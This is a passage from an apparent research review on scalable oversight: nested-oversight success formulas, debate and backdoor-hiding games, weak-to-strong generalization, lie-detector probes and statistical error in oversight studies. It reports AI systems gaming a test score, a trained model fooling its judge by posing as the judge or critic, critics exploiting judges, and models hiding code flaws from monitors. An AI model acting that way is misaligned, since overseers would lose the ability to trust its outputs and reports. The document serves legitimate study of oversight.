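$$P(n)=\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}p(G_j,H_j)$$

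Here $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the two sides' game ratings at each step. If the first overseer's rating is set to zero, they are

$$G_j=\frac{j\,m_G\Delta}{n},\qquad H_j=D-m_H\Delta+\frac{(j+1)\,m_H\Delta}{n}$$

The general gap $\Delta$ is the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. The domain gap $D$ is the difference in their ratings at the game itself. The slopes $m_G$ and $m_H$ are the values of $\alpha$ for overseers and overseen systems. When both slopes are 1, the formula simplifies to

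$$P(n)=\left(1+10^{(D-\Delta+\Delta/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

Suppose the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0. The final system is then much more capable overall than the first overseer, but only as good at evading oversight as the overseer is at catching it. With a slope of 1, a system only as capable overall as the first overseer would be 400 points worse at evading than the overseer is at catching, so this game strongly favours overseers.

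| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of success per step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 points | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 267 points | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 300 points | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Two steps work best here, though they raise the chance of success by only eight percentage points.

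If the game favours neither side at equal ability, the domain gap is also 400. A single step then succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when the slopes are equal and neither side has an initial advantage.

The slopes also matter a great deal. In the next table, the slopes vary, while the general gap stays at 400 and overseers have the same 400-point advantage at equal ability.

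| Overseer's slope | Overseen system's slope | Best number of steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |

Doubling the overseen system's slope cuts the chance of success from 58% to 12%. If overseers do not get better at the game as they become more capable, a chain has no advantage over a single step. A forecaster therefore needs good estimates of both slopes as well as the current gap.

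### Why debate's estimate is close to 50%

Debate's 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing between the two answers. Engels and colleagues point out that this guessing rate is why debate's estimated success settles near 50% as the gap grows. Elasky and colleagues describe 51.7% as the highest success rate of the four games, but it is not directly comparable with the other three estimates, which are much lower, because a player making random moves in those games almost never wins.

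A judge who knew 3.4% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 51.7%. The estimate therefore suggests that a much weaker judge would learn almost nothing from the debate, not that debate would be four or five times as reliable as the other forms of oversight.

The Elo formula hides this difference because it treats a 50% win rate as a match between equals. It can also predict scores below the guessing rate for a sufficiently weak judge. Jiang's results on the hardest questions show that judges can do worse than guessing.

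The slopes for debate are more encouraging than the estimate. Judges' accuracy rose with their own skill and did not fall as debaters improved, as one would expect if the two debaters' skills cancel out. Engels and colleagues found similar trends on three of their four question sets, but ratings on the fourth were mostly flat for both roles. They drew only 20 questions from each set.

### What the estimates depend on

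Chatbot Arena ratings measure which replies people prefer, and people may prefer a reply for its style. Engels and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the irregularities in their counting game. If voters can hardly tell the strongest models apart, those models' ratings will be close together, and a small difference in rating could hide a large difference in ability. The fitted slopes would then be wrong, and a 400-point gap would not represent the same difference in ability across the scale. People have no Chatbot Arena rating, so the estimates cannot be applied directly to a human overseer.

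The models scored between 1103 and 1377 points, so none was 400 points ahead of another. The estimates therefore depend on the fitted lines holding beyond the data.

In Backdoor Code, how far the attackers' fitted line can be extended depends on what causes its slope. Within the tested range, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest overseers. The 10.0% estimate comes from extending the attackers' steep line. That line rose because more capable models produced hidden flaws that worked more often, though the working flaws were no harder to detect. Once models almost always produce flaws that work, they can't improve further in this way, and the estimate would be too pessimistic. If later models also learn to hide flaws better, the line could keep rising. Engels and colleagues only prompted their models to deceive, so the data are weak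 evidence about models trained to do it.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 76% of the time, which gives 58% overall under this assumption. The overall figure would be 76% if both steps always succeeded or failed together, and 52% if they never failed together. Engels and colleagues note that links between steps could make errors worse or milder. For example, an overseer might approve a model with a hidden flaw, and that model might then miss the same flaw in its successor.

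Winning one oversight game also falls far short of showing that a model can be trusted to oversee the next model. A model that fails to hide one flaw in a program could still hide another later. Engels and colleagues consider repeating the whole process when any failure is permanent. If each run fails with probability $f$, the chance of getting through $k$ runs is $(1-f)^k$. For a 90% chance of getting through 100 runs, $f$ can be at most about 0.1%.

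### Later evidence on the gap

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the four games with newer models. *FormalJudge* (2026) reports the most similar later experiment, in which Qwen-2.5 models of four sizes looked for deception in records of actions by models of the same four sizes. Ordinary model judges were less accurate when the judged model was larger, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. These results support the idea that a wider gap makes oversight harder, but they do not test the curve Engels and colleagues fitted.

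The same experiment suggests that the curve depends on what the judge has to do. In the paper's proposed method, the judge only extracts simple facts from the record, and a logic program combines them into a verdict. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter judge assessed 72-billion-parameter systems far more accurately than any of the ordinary model judges did. Someone must be able to write the requirements as logical rules, which is much easier for a ban on deleting files than for the quality of a research plan.

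## Whether results hold on new data, larger models and under training

A fitted curve or a promising score helps a forecaster only if it still holds when conditions change. Nobody can yet test whether today's results carry over to superhuman systems. The closest evidence comes from tests of smaller changes, in which researchers have applied methods to new tasks, given supervisors unfamiliar data, used larger models and trained systems to win an overseer's approval.

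### An automated search for better methods

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported a very high PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on three tasks: predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking computer programs.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem as research agents. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings, while a server that held the true answers returned a PGR for each submission. Their best method reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. That score probably overstates how well the method would do on fresh data, because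 the agents gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted and unlimited feedback effectively turned the test set into a validation set.

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, with the code score still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much weaker on code.

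Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and data showing which replies people found more helpful. The method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the research post, it had reached 0.78 on the chat task. The method that reached 0.97 therefore appears not to have been tested on production infrastructure.

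The method corrects weak labels by combining them with the strong model's own preferences. Suppose weak labels are right 70% of the time and one of them favours reply A. If the strong model gives reply B a 90% chance of being better, the combined estimate for B is 79%, so the label changes. If the strong model gives B only 55%, A is still 66% likely to be better, so the label stays. On the production data, Sonnet's preferences were too slight to correct many labels.

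Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit what the model knew, because they had it choose between A and B with a single token, without reasoning first. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. The model, the data and the training infrastructure all changed at once, so it is unclear which change removed the gain.

The failures on code and on Sonnet 4 both involved methods that relied on the strong model's predictions before training. A developer can measure how confident those predictions are without knowing the correct answers, so low confidence might be an early warning that such a method will not transfer. This check would miss a model that was confident but wrong.

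Testing a method on harder questions from the same subject may not show that it transfers. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the harder questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets. They also warn that a good method can perform poorly with small models. Approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed in their experiments, but might work with more capable models.

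### Supervisors with unfamiliar data

In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from, but people overseeing very capable systems will often have to judge unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a radiologist who misreads scans because they come from a different machine.

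In one experiment, a weak image classifier was trained on ordinary photographs and then labeled corrupted versions, such as blurred ones, for a stronger model to learn from. The stronger model did worse than the weak classifier on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

Their proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much to trust each one. The student minimises

$$L=\text{CE}\left(f_s(x),\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i f_i(x)\right),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i=1$$

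where $f_s$ is the student's prediction, $f_i$ is the prediction of supervisor $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the weight on that supervisor. Training adjusts the student and the weights in turn. A student could cheat by putting all the weight on whichever supervisor agrees with its own early guesses. To prevent this, RAVEN starts with equal weights and uses only examples on which all the supervisors agree.

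The table gives PGR as a percentage. The RAVEN figures are for three supervisors. The image figures for unfamiliar data are averages over wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new time periods.

| Task | Ordinary training, familiar data | Ordinary training, unfamiliar data | RAVEN, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 61% | 2% | 16% |
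| Amazon reviews, Llama models | 31% | 11% | 75% |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen models | 53% | 30% | 86% |
| Harmlessness preferences | 23% | 22% | 59% |

Unfamiliar data nearly eliminated the gain on images, reduced it on reviews and hardly affected it on preferences. The text comparisons probably understate the effect, because students in the unfamiliar condition had more training examples. The confidence loss, which had helped a lot in the 2023 experiments, recovered only 2.8% on the unfamiliar images.

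RAVEN's percentages are hard to interpret without the accuracies. On the Llama reviews, recovering 75% of the gap added only three percentage points. On the wildlife photographs, RAVEN added nine points, raising accuracy from 43.8% to 52.8%, but a student trained on true answers reached 94.8%.

The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even without access to the true answers. That would be useful for human oversight, because people may not know which expert to trust on a new kind of problem. But the supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random starting settings, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety of human annotators. Reweighting also can't remove an error that all the supervisors share.

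### Training a system to win the judge's approval

Most experiments so far have not trained the stronger model to win the overseer's approval, which is what RLHF does. Such training can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the overseer's mistakes, so an overseer that is reliable at first may become unreliable as training continues.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training debaters, after a 2023 attempt produced no significant increase. Debaters in both studies argued for assigned answers to two-choice questions about stories.

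*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to how developers train models. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human raters. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answers were correct. The reward $r$ was the share of eight independent verdicts that accepted the solution. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solutions also wrote critiques, for which it earned $1-r$. The researchers kept the judge fixed and used true answers only to measure the results and to train a comparison model as the ceiling.

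Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to whether the answers were right. The model began to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

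With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for the model trained on true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training.

Debate reportedly recovered 45% of the performance gap, measured from the peak score of the version without a critic. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is normally measured from the weak model's own score, which was 66.7% here. On that basis, debate recovered about 76% of the gap and training without a critic about 56%. The 45% is therefore not directly comparable with PGRs from weak-to-strong experiments.

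Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless something restricts them. Researchers can easily spot a critic that wins almost every time, even without knowing the correct answers, but they might miss a less extreme bias.

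Other changes to the procedure had mixed effects:

- Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster reward hacking than showing it one.
- A judge with no hidden reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its verdict was easier to hack. Letting the model reply to the critic largely made up for this.
- Prompting the model to give wrong answers had little lasting effect, because training for reward overrode the prompt. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and leave misbehaviour that a model has learned in training to future work.

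With the weakened judge, the exchange improved accuracy even though the arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations, and the model replied with accusations in capital letters.

In a separate test, the researchers used true answers to train the critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions well but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. A critic's advantage over the judge, which predicted the benefit of debate in Elasky's experiments, may therefore help little if the judge does not respond to good arguments.

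### A similar experiment with a different result

Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge and compared them with a model trained on true answers. The debaters' solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and the reward hacking worsened during training.

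Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the models and problems. Wells's model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had nearly mastered its easier problem set before training, and Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. But Kenton's own critic also hacked the judge until the researchers limited its length, so both experiments suggest that an unrestricted critic tends to hack the judge.

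Solutions can improve while judging gets worse, as happened here, if the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but only 30% and 5% after the critic has learned to attack everything. The model still gets rewarded more often for right solutions, so it keeps learning to solve problems. But anyone who used this judge to check outputs would now reject 70% of the right ones. Rising accuracy during debate training is therefore not evidence that oversight is becoming more reliable.

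Results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed outside critic did no better than having no critic. They cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by selecting the best of many sampled outputs. Gould and colleagues found that critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of debates may be a poor predictor of how well a model trained on its verdicts performs. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that a small number of wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in learning. It notes that earlier analyses mostly studied the game between debaters and ignored what a model learns from it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in a related game between trained agents, even though they had carefully matched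 the rewards to the theory's assumptions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also treats preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

### Lie detectors in place of a judge

An overseer can also look inside a model instead of reading its arguments. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested this at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Their method has four steps:

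1. Train a probe on a model's internal activations to distinguish truthful responses from deceptive ones.
2. Run the probe on each response during labelling and flag those that look deceptive.
3. Send flagged responses to an expensive, trusted labeller and the rest to a cheap one that a plausible lie can fool.
4. Train a reward model on the labels, then train the main model to earn its reward.

The researchers used Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. Less deception escaped detection as the models grew, at least when the probe was strict enough to flag 80% or more of the deceptive responses. At the strictest setting, which flagged 99% of them, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. Larger models could have been harder to oversee, because they are better at exploiting a flawed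 reward.

This is the clearest case here of oversight improving with scale, but it does not show that a fixed overseer can keep up with a stronger system. The probe reads the activations of the model it oversees, and those activations separate truth from deception more cleanly in larger models. The probe therefore improved along with the model, but human overseers will not improve in this way.

The remaining 14% also shows how training can weaken an overseer. The probe missed only 1% of deceptive responses in the data used for training, but it must have missed at least 14% of those the trained model produced for undetected deception to reach 14%. A forecast based on the original 1% would have been badly wrong, even for the largest model.

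Probes trained on two other datasets let through about as little deception as the original probe, but wrongly flagged many more honest responses. At a setting that caught 90% of deceptive responses, the original probe flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9% from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The other probes flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Similarly, when the researchers trained the probe on text written by other models and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own responses, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at strict settings.

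A trusted labeller can correct these false alarms, but has to review every flagged response. Out of 10,000 honest Qwen responses, the original probe would send 190 for review, while the worst transferred probe would send 6,700. On tasks beyond human ability, there may be no trusted labeller. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version that rejects every flagged response. It worked almost as well as the full method when false alarms were rare, but with the worst transferred probe it would reject two-thirds of the honest responses.

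The test was also easy in that the lies contradicted information in the conversation, so a monitor that only read the text could have spotted them. The researchers think such monitors would probably outperform probes on this dataset.

### What has broken results most often

Unfamiliar data has caused the widest range of failures. It made students worse than their supervisors, halved the PGR of the agents' best method on code, made another method harmful and multiplied a detector's false alarms. Some results held, including the best method's score on mathematics and ordinary training on harmlessness preferences. The failures are fewer than they look, because the 19 types of image corruption came from one experiment.

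Training against a judge has caused the most consistent failures. Kenton's judge became less reliable without a critic, and unrestricted critics exploited the judge in both Kenton's and Wells's experiments. Debate with word limits was the exception, and Kenton's team adopted those limits after seeing the unrestricted version fail.

Larger models have not caused failures as consistently. The lie detectors improved with scale, and the disappointing Sonnet 4 trial used different data as well as a different model, so the change of model may not explain its result. Basic effects also seem to transfer better than improvements tuned on one benchmark, as EleutherAI's earlier results suggested.

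Most of this evidence comes from five research projects. All five used tasks with known answers, and none tested human overseers. In the closest comparable test with people, Jain returned to the same raters and found that showing them the AI's evidence no longer helped significantly. In most of these cases, the researchers needed the true answers to discover that a result had failed to carry over. On tasks that no human can do, the same failures could go unnoticed.

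## How much random error the published figures carry

If a method scores 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, part of the difference could be luck in which questions the researchers used, how a training run went or who took part. The standard error is roughly how far a figure would move by chance if someone repeated the study with new questions, runs or people. The range within two standard errors of the measured value, called the 95% interval, contains the true value about 95% of the time.

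Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that scores on most question-and-answer tests of AI models came without error bars. According to *evalci* (2026), one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

### Why PGR is noisy

PGR divides one difference by another, so a small gap between supervisor and ceiling magnifies any error in the scores. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested a new training method on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

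| Student and problems | Accuracy, before → after | PGR, before → after | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2% → 81.5% | 7% → 121% | 5.6 points |
| Llama 3, MATH | 18.2% → 35.2% | 36% → 121% | 20.0 points |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4% → 72.9% | 51% → 90% | 27.3 points |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8% → 21.8% | 66% → 127% | 8.2 points |

Llama's accuracy rose 17 points on MATH and only 6.3 on GSM8K, yet its performance gap recovered (PGR) rose more on GSM8K. The gap between the weak model's accuracy and the strong model's ceiling on GSM8K is only 5.6 points, so each point of accuracy adds about 18 percentage points to PGR.

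PGR has a negative denominator when the weak supervisor outperforms the strong ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid in that case. Some of EleutherAI's probe results had PGRs too low to fit on its graph. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) says that its variations in PGR between weak models "do not provide meaningful insights". Burns and colleagues took medians across their language tasks, which limits the effect of a few extreme ratios.

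The standard error of PGR follows from how each score affects it. Write $P$ for PGR and $G$ for the gap between ceiling and supervisor. Small errors $e_s$, $e_w$ and $e_c$ in the student's, supervisor's and ceiling's scores change $P$ by about

$$\Delta P \approx \frac{e_s-(1-P)\,e_w-P\,e_c}{G}$$

If the errors are independent, their variances add. With standard errors $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_c$,

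$$\text{SE}(P)\approx\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+(1-P)^2\sigma_w^2+P^2\sigma_c^2}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, as expected from 700 to 950 test questions. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5, and its standard error is $(1.5/10)\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 0.18. The 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.86, which covers both a poor result and a very good one. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 30 points, with the student still halfway, the standard error would fall to about 0.06 and the interval would be 0.38 to 0.62.

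The formula stops working when the gap is not much larger than its standard error. In this example the standard error is 2.1 points, so the true gap could be zero even if the measured gap is four points.

### Shared questions and repeated training runs

Researchers usually test all three models on the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises all three scores together and some of the error cancels. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, which Miller uses in his examples, the standard error falls from 0.18 to 0.13. He recommends comparing models question by question for the same reason.

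Scoring models on the same questions does not remove the randomness in training. A number called the seed determines random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. Few estimates seem to exist of how much PGR varies between seeds, so a forecaster has to rely on results from other kinds of fine-tuning. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), scores for a 4-billion-parameter model mostly had standard deviations of one to three points over three seeds, though one reached 6.9. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that on small datasets some runs did little better than always giving the most common answer.

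If each model's true accuracy varied by two points from one training run to the next, the standard error of PGR in the example with the ten-point gap and shared questions would rise from 0.13 to 0.28. Training each model five times would lower it to about 0.17. After that, adding questions would reduce the error more than adding runs.

Repeating the fine-tuning also leaves out variation in pre-training. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that fine-tuned models' generalisation had a standard deviation of 0.036 between pre-training seeds and 0.021 between fine-tuning seeds. Weak-to-strong studies normally fine-tune a single pre-trained model of each size. The next generation of models will come from new pre-training runs, so even a very precise PGR for today's model may be a poor estimate of its successor's.

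*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Weak-to-strong researchers could do something similar by training one student twice on the same labels and measuring how much PGR changes before they credit a new method with an improvement.

### How many judgments a human study needs

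The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To detect a difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the study needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent judgments. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 350 per arm. Telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Rahman's study had 448 sessions per protocol, but Michael's had 154 debates and 96 consultancies between human experts.

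In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues report that 57.6% of judges (53 of 92) were right after a debate. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. There is stronger evidence that the judges improved on their first answers, because each judge is compared with themselves. After the debate, 19 judges changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, a gain of 16 points with an interval of about 7 to 26.

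The nine-point advantage over consultancy has an interval of roughly −6 to +24. With groups of this size, a difference must be about 21 points or larger to have an 80% chance of being detected. Carro and colleagues did calculate power in advance, and found that they needed at least 200 participants to detect a medium-sized interaction between protocol and prior belief. They had 507, but split across five conditions.

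Recchia and colleagues planned for 90% power to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, or four more right answers out of 48. Their result was more precise than planned because scores varied by only four to six points between people in the same group. The difference between the groups has an interval of about −3 to +1 points, so the null result makes even a two-point benefit from the guidance unlikely on those questions.

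### Judgments that are not independent

These sample sizes assume independent judgments, but one person usually answers many questions and many people often answer the same one. If each cluster contains $m$ judgments, and two judgments from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Four of Bowman's participants answered about 100 MMLU questions each with the model's help, for a total of about 400 answers. If the correlation between one person's answers is just 0.05, the variance of the average is about 6 times what it would be for independent answers. The 400 answers then carry as much information as about 67 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 75.4% accuracy grows from 4 points to 10. Even that is optimistic, because four people are too few to show how much people differ.

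Questions cluster too, for instance when several concern the same passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error, making the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Carro's debates covered ten topics. Model judges' verdicts on the same topic had a correlation of at most 0.04. If human judges' verdicts were similarly correlated, the margin of error on the 57.6% would widen from 10 points to about 12.

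Differences between questions can add far more random error than differences between people. In Recchia's main experiment, the standard deviation on a log-odds scale was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants. Averaged over 48 questions and 106 people, the questions contribute about 19 times as much variance as the people. Much of the variance from questions cancels in a comparison between two groups who answer the same questions, but it remains in an estimate of how reliable oversight is, which is what a forecaster needs.

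GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of those 48 questions, so the experiment's evidence about false acceptance comes from 12 examples, however many people judged them. Experiments with model judges are also limited by the number of questions. Kenton's 2024 comparison had 128 per task. On the assumptions in Miller's worked example, a comparison on one task would reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more. Miller's rule of thumb is at least 1,000 questions, which is enough to detect a three-point difference.

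### Variation between designs

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the same design. It leaves out the variation that comes from choices such as which model judges and how the prompt is worded. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) included both sources of variation in tests of safety and ideology and found that the correct standard errors were two to three times the usual ones. The gap grows with more data, because extra items reduce the sampling error but not the variation from these choices.

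In Elasky's debate experiment, the gains across five pairings of debaters and judge had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, but the smallest gains the experiment could detect imply sampling errors of only one to two points. Changing the judge's prompt for one pairing shifted its gain by 6.7 points.

The studies with human judges vary in the same way. Across the six sets of human-judged debates in the earlier comparison, accuracy after debate ranged from 57.6% to 84%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The sampling error was about 2 points in Rahman's study, 3 in Michael's debates between people and 5 in Carro's. If a seventh study differed from these six as much as they differ from each other, the 95% prediction interval for its accuracy would be roughly 47% to 97%, which covers nearly the whole range from chance to perfect accuracy. Collecting thousands more judgments in any one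 of these designs would hardly narrow that interval.

PGR also varies between tasks. With a 30-point gap and the errors assumed earlier, chance would explain only a small part of the difference in PGR between language benchmarks and reward modelling in the 2023 experiments. A forecaster therefore learns more from testing a new kind of task or overseer than from repeating an old experiment with a larger sample.

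### Picking winners

Someone who runs 20 independent tests of useless methods has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to allow for this when ranking several models on shared questions, where even six models make 15 pairs to compare. Carro and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. An exact test of their 19 corrections against 4 reversals gives a p-value of about 0.003 without the Holm correction, and they report 0.028.

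The choice of test can also make a chance result look real. EleutherAI's p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 for the confidence loss come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. But counting wins, 16 out of 21, would give a one-sided p-value of 0.013, so an analyst who chose the test after seeing the results could have reported a clear success.

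Choosing the best of several methods by test score inflates the winner's score, even if nobody runs a significance test. In the example with the ten-point gap, suppose ten methods all have a true PGR of 0.5. They share a supervisor and a ceiling, so their scores differ only through the student's error, which adds a standard error of 0.15 to each PGR. If those errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.73 on average. The automated researchers at Anthropic could submit far more than ten attempts to the same test set.

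Testing the same trained models on a second set of data shows how much of a high score was luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an image classifier that averaged 94.42% accuracy but passed 95% with some random seeds, making over a tenth fewer errors than average. The paper also compares each run's scores on two separate sets of images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the correlation between those scores as only 3.1%, so seeds that did well on one set had almost no advantage on the other. The 2026 paper's own measurements, of whether a model provably keeps its answer when the input changes slightly, gave correlations of 96.3% and 45.5%, which suggests that some training runs really are better than others, although a single test set cannot show which.

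Journals and researchers can also inflate published effects by publishing only statistically significant results. Suppose debate truly raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and many teams run studies with 100 judgments per arm. About 32% of the studies will find a significant effect, and the average gain measured in those studies will be 17.5 points instead of the true gain of 10. Nobody knows how many oversight studies remain unpublished. Parrish's two null results were published, which suggests that researchers in the field do not hide all their failures.

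Recchia and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to choose them after seeing the data. In their first wave, the harm from guidance was statistically significant on all three measures, with p-values from 0.018 to 0.029, but in the full sample it was not significant on any of them. If they had stopped after the first wave, they would have reported that the guidance does harm.

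## What an extrapolation from these results assumes

A study with no random error at all would still describe only its own models, tasks and people. To get from such studies to the oversight of systems that outperform every human, a forecaster has to assume something like this:

1. The experiment's score measures the reliability that matters, including how often overseers miss rare, serious errors.
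2. Weak models and non-experts make the kinds of mistakes that people will make when they oversee superhuman systems.
3. The strong model's knowledge did not come from human text about the same tasks, and the model will not learn to imitate its overseer's mistakes.
4. Reliability changes smoothly as the capability gap widens.
5. The overseen model is not trying to mislead anyone, or the experiment simulates the attempt well.
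6. Tasks with known answers resemble tasks without them.
7. Oversight methods and AI assistants improve at a predictable pace.

A false premise does not mean that oversight will fail. It means that the experiments say less about whether it will.

### Rare and serious errors

Safety standards for other dangerous technologies set limits far below any error rate in the oversight literature. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft and a core damage rate below 1 in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors.

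Current experiments are far too small to show reliability of that kind. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions. Even if participants had caught all 12 errors, their underlying false acceptance rate could still have been as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 wrong outputs and overseers who accepted none of them.

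Accepting only confident verdicts reduces errors but still leaves many. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time. Those who were at least 85% confident were right 75.0% of the time, but accepting only their verdicts discards nearly three-quarters of the judgments.

Combining several checks makes the premise easier to defend, but less so when the checks share weaknesses, as they often do. Four checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. But Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, warn that a strong model can become confidently wrong on examples in its weak teacher's blind spots. If every check misses the same 1% of errors, adding more checks can't bring the miss rate below 1%.

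### Whether the stand-ins make human mistakes

Carro and colleagues tried to simulate mistaken human judges by instructing models to hold false beliefs. People who really held such beliefs went from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to hold them, went from 13.1% to 8.1%. Three of the four other commercial models improved, but even the largest improvement, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, was only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models may have been following their instructions, which is a good reason not to use them as substitutes for people with mistaken beliefs.

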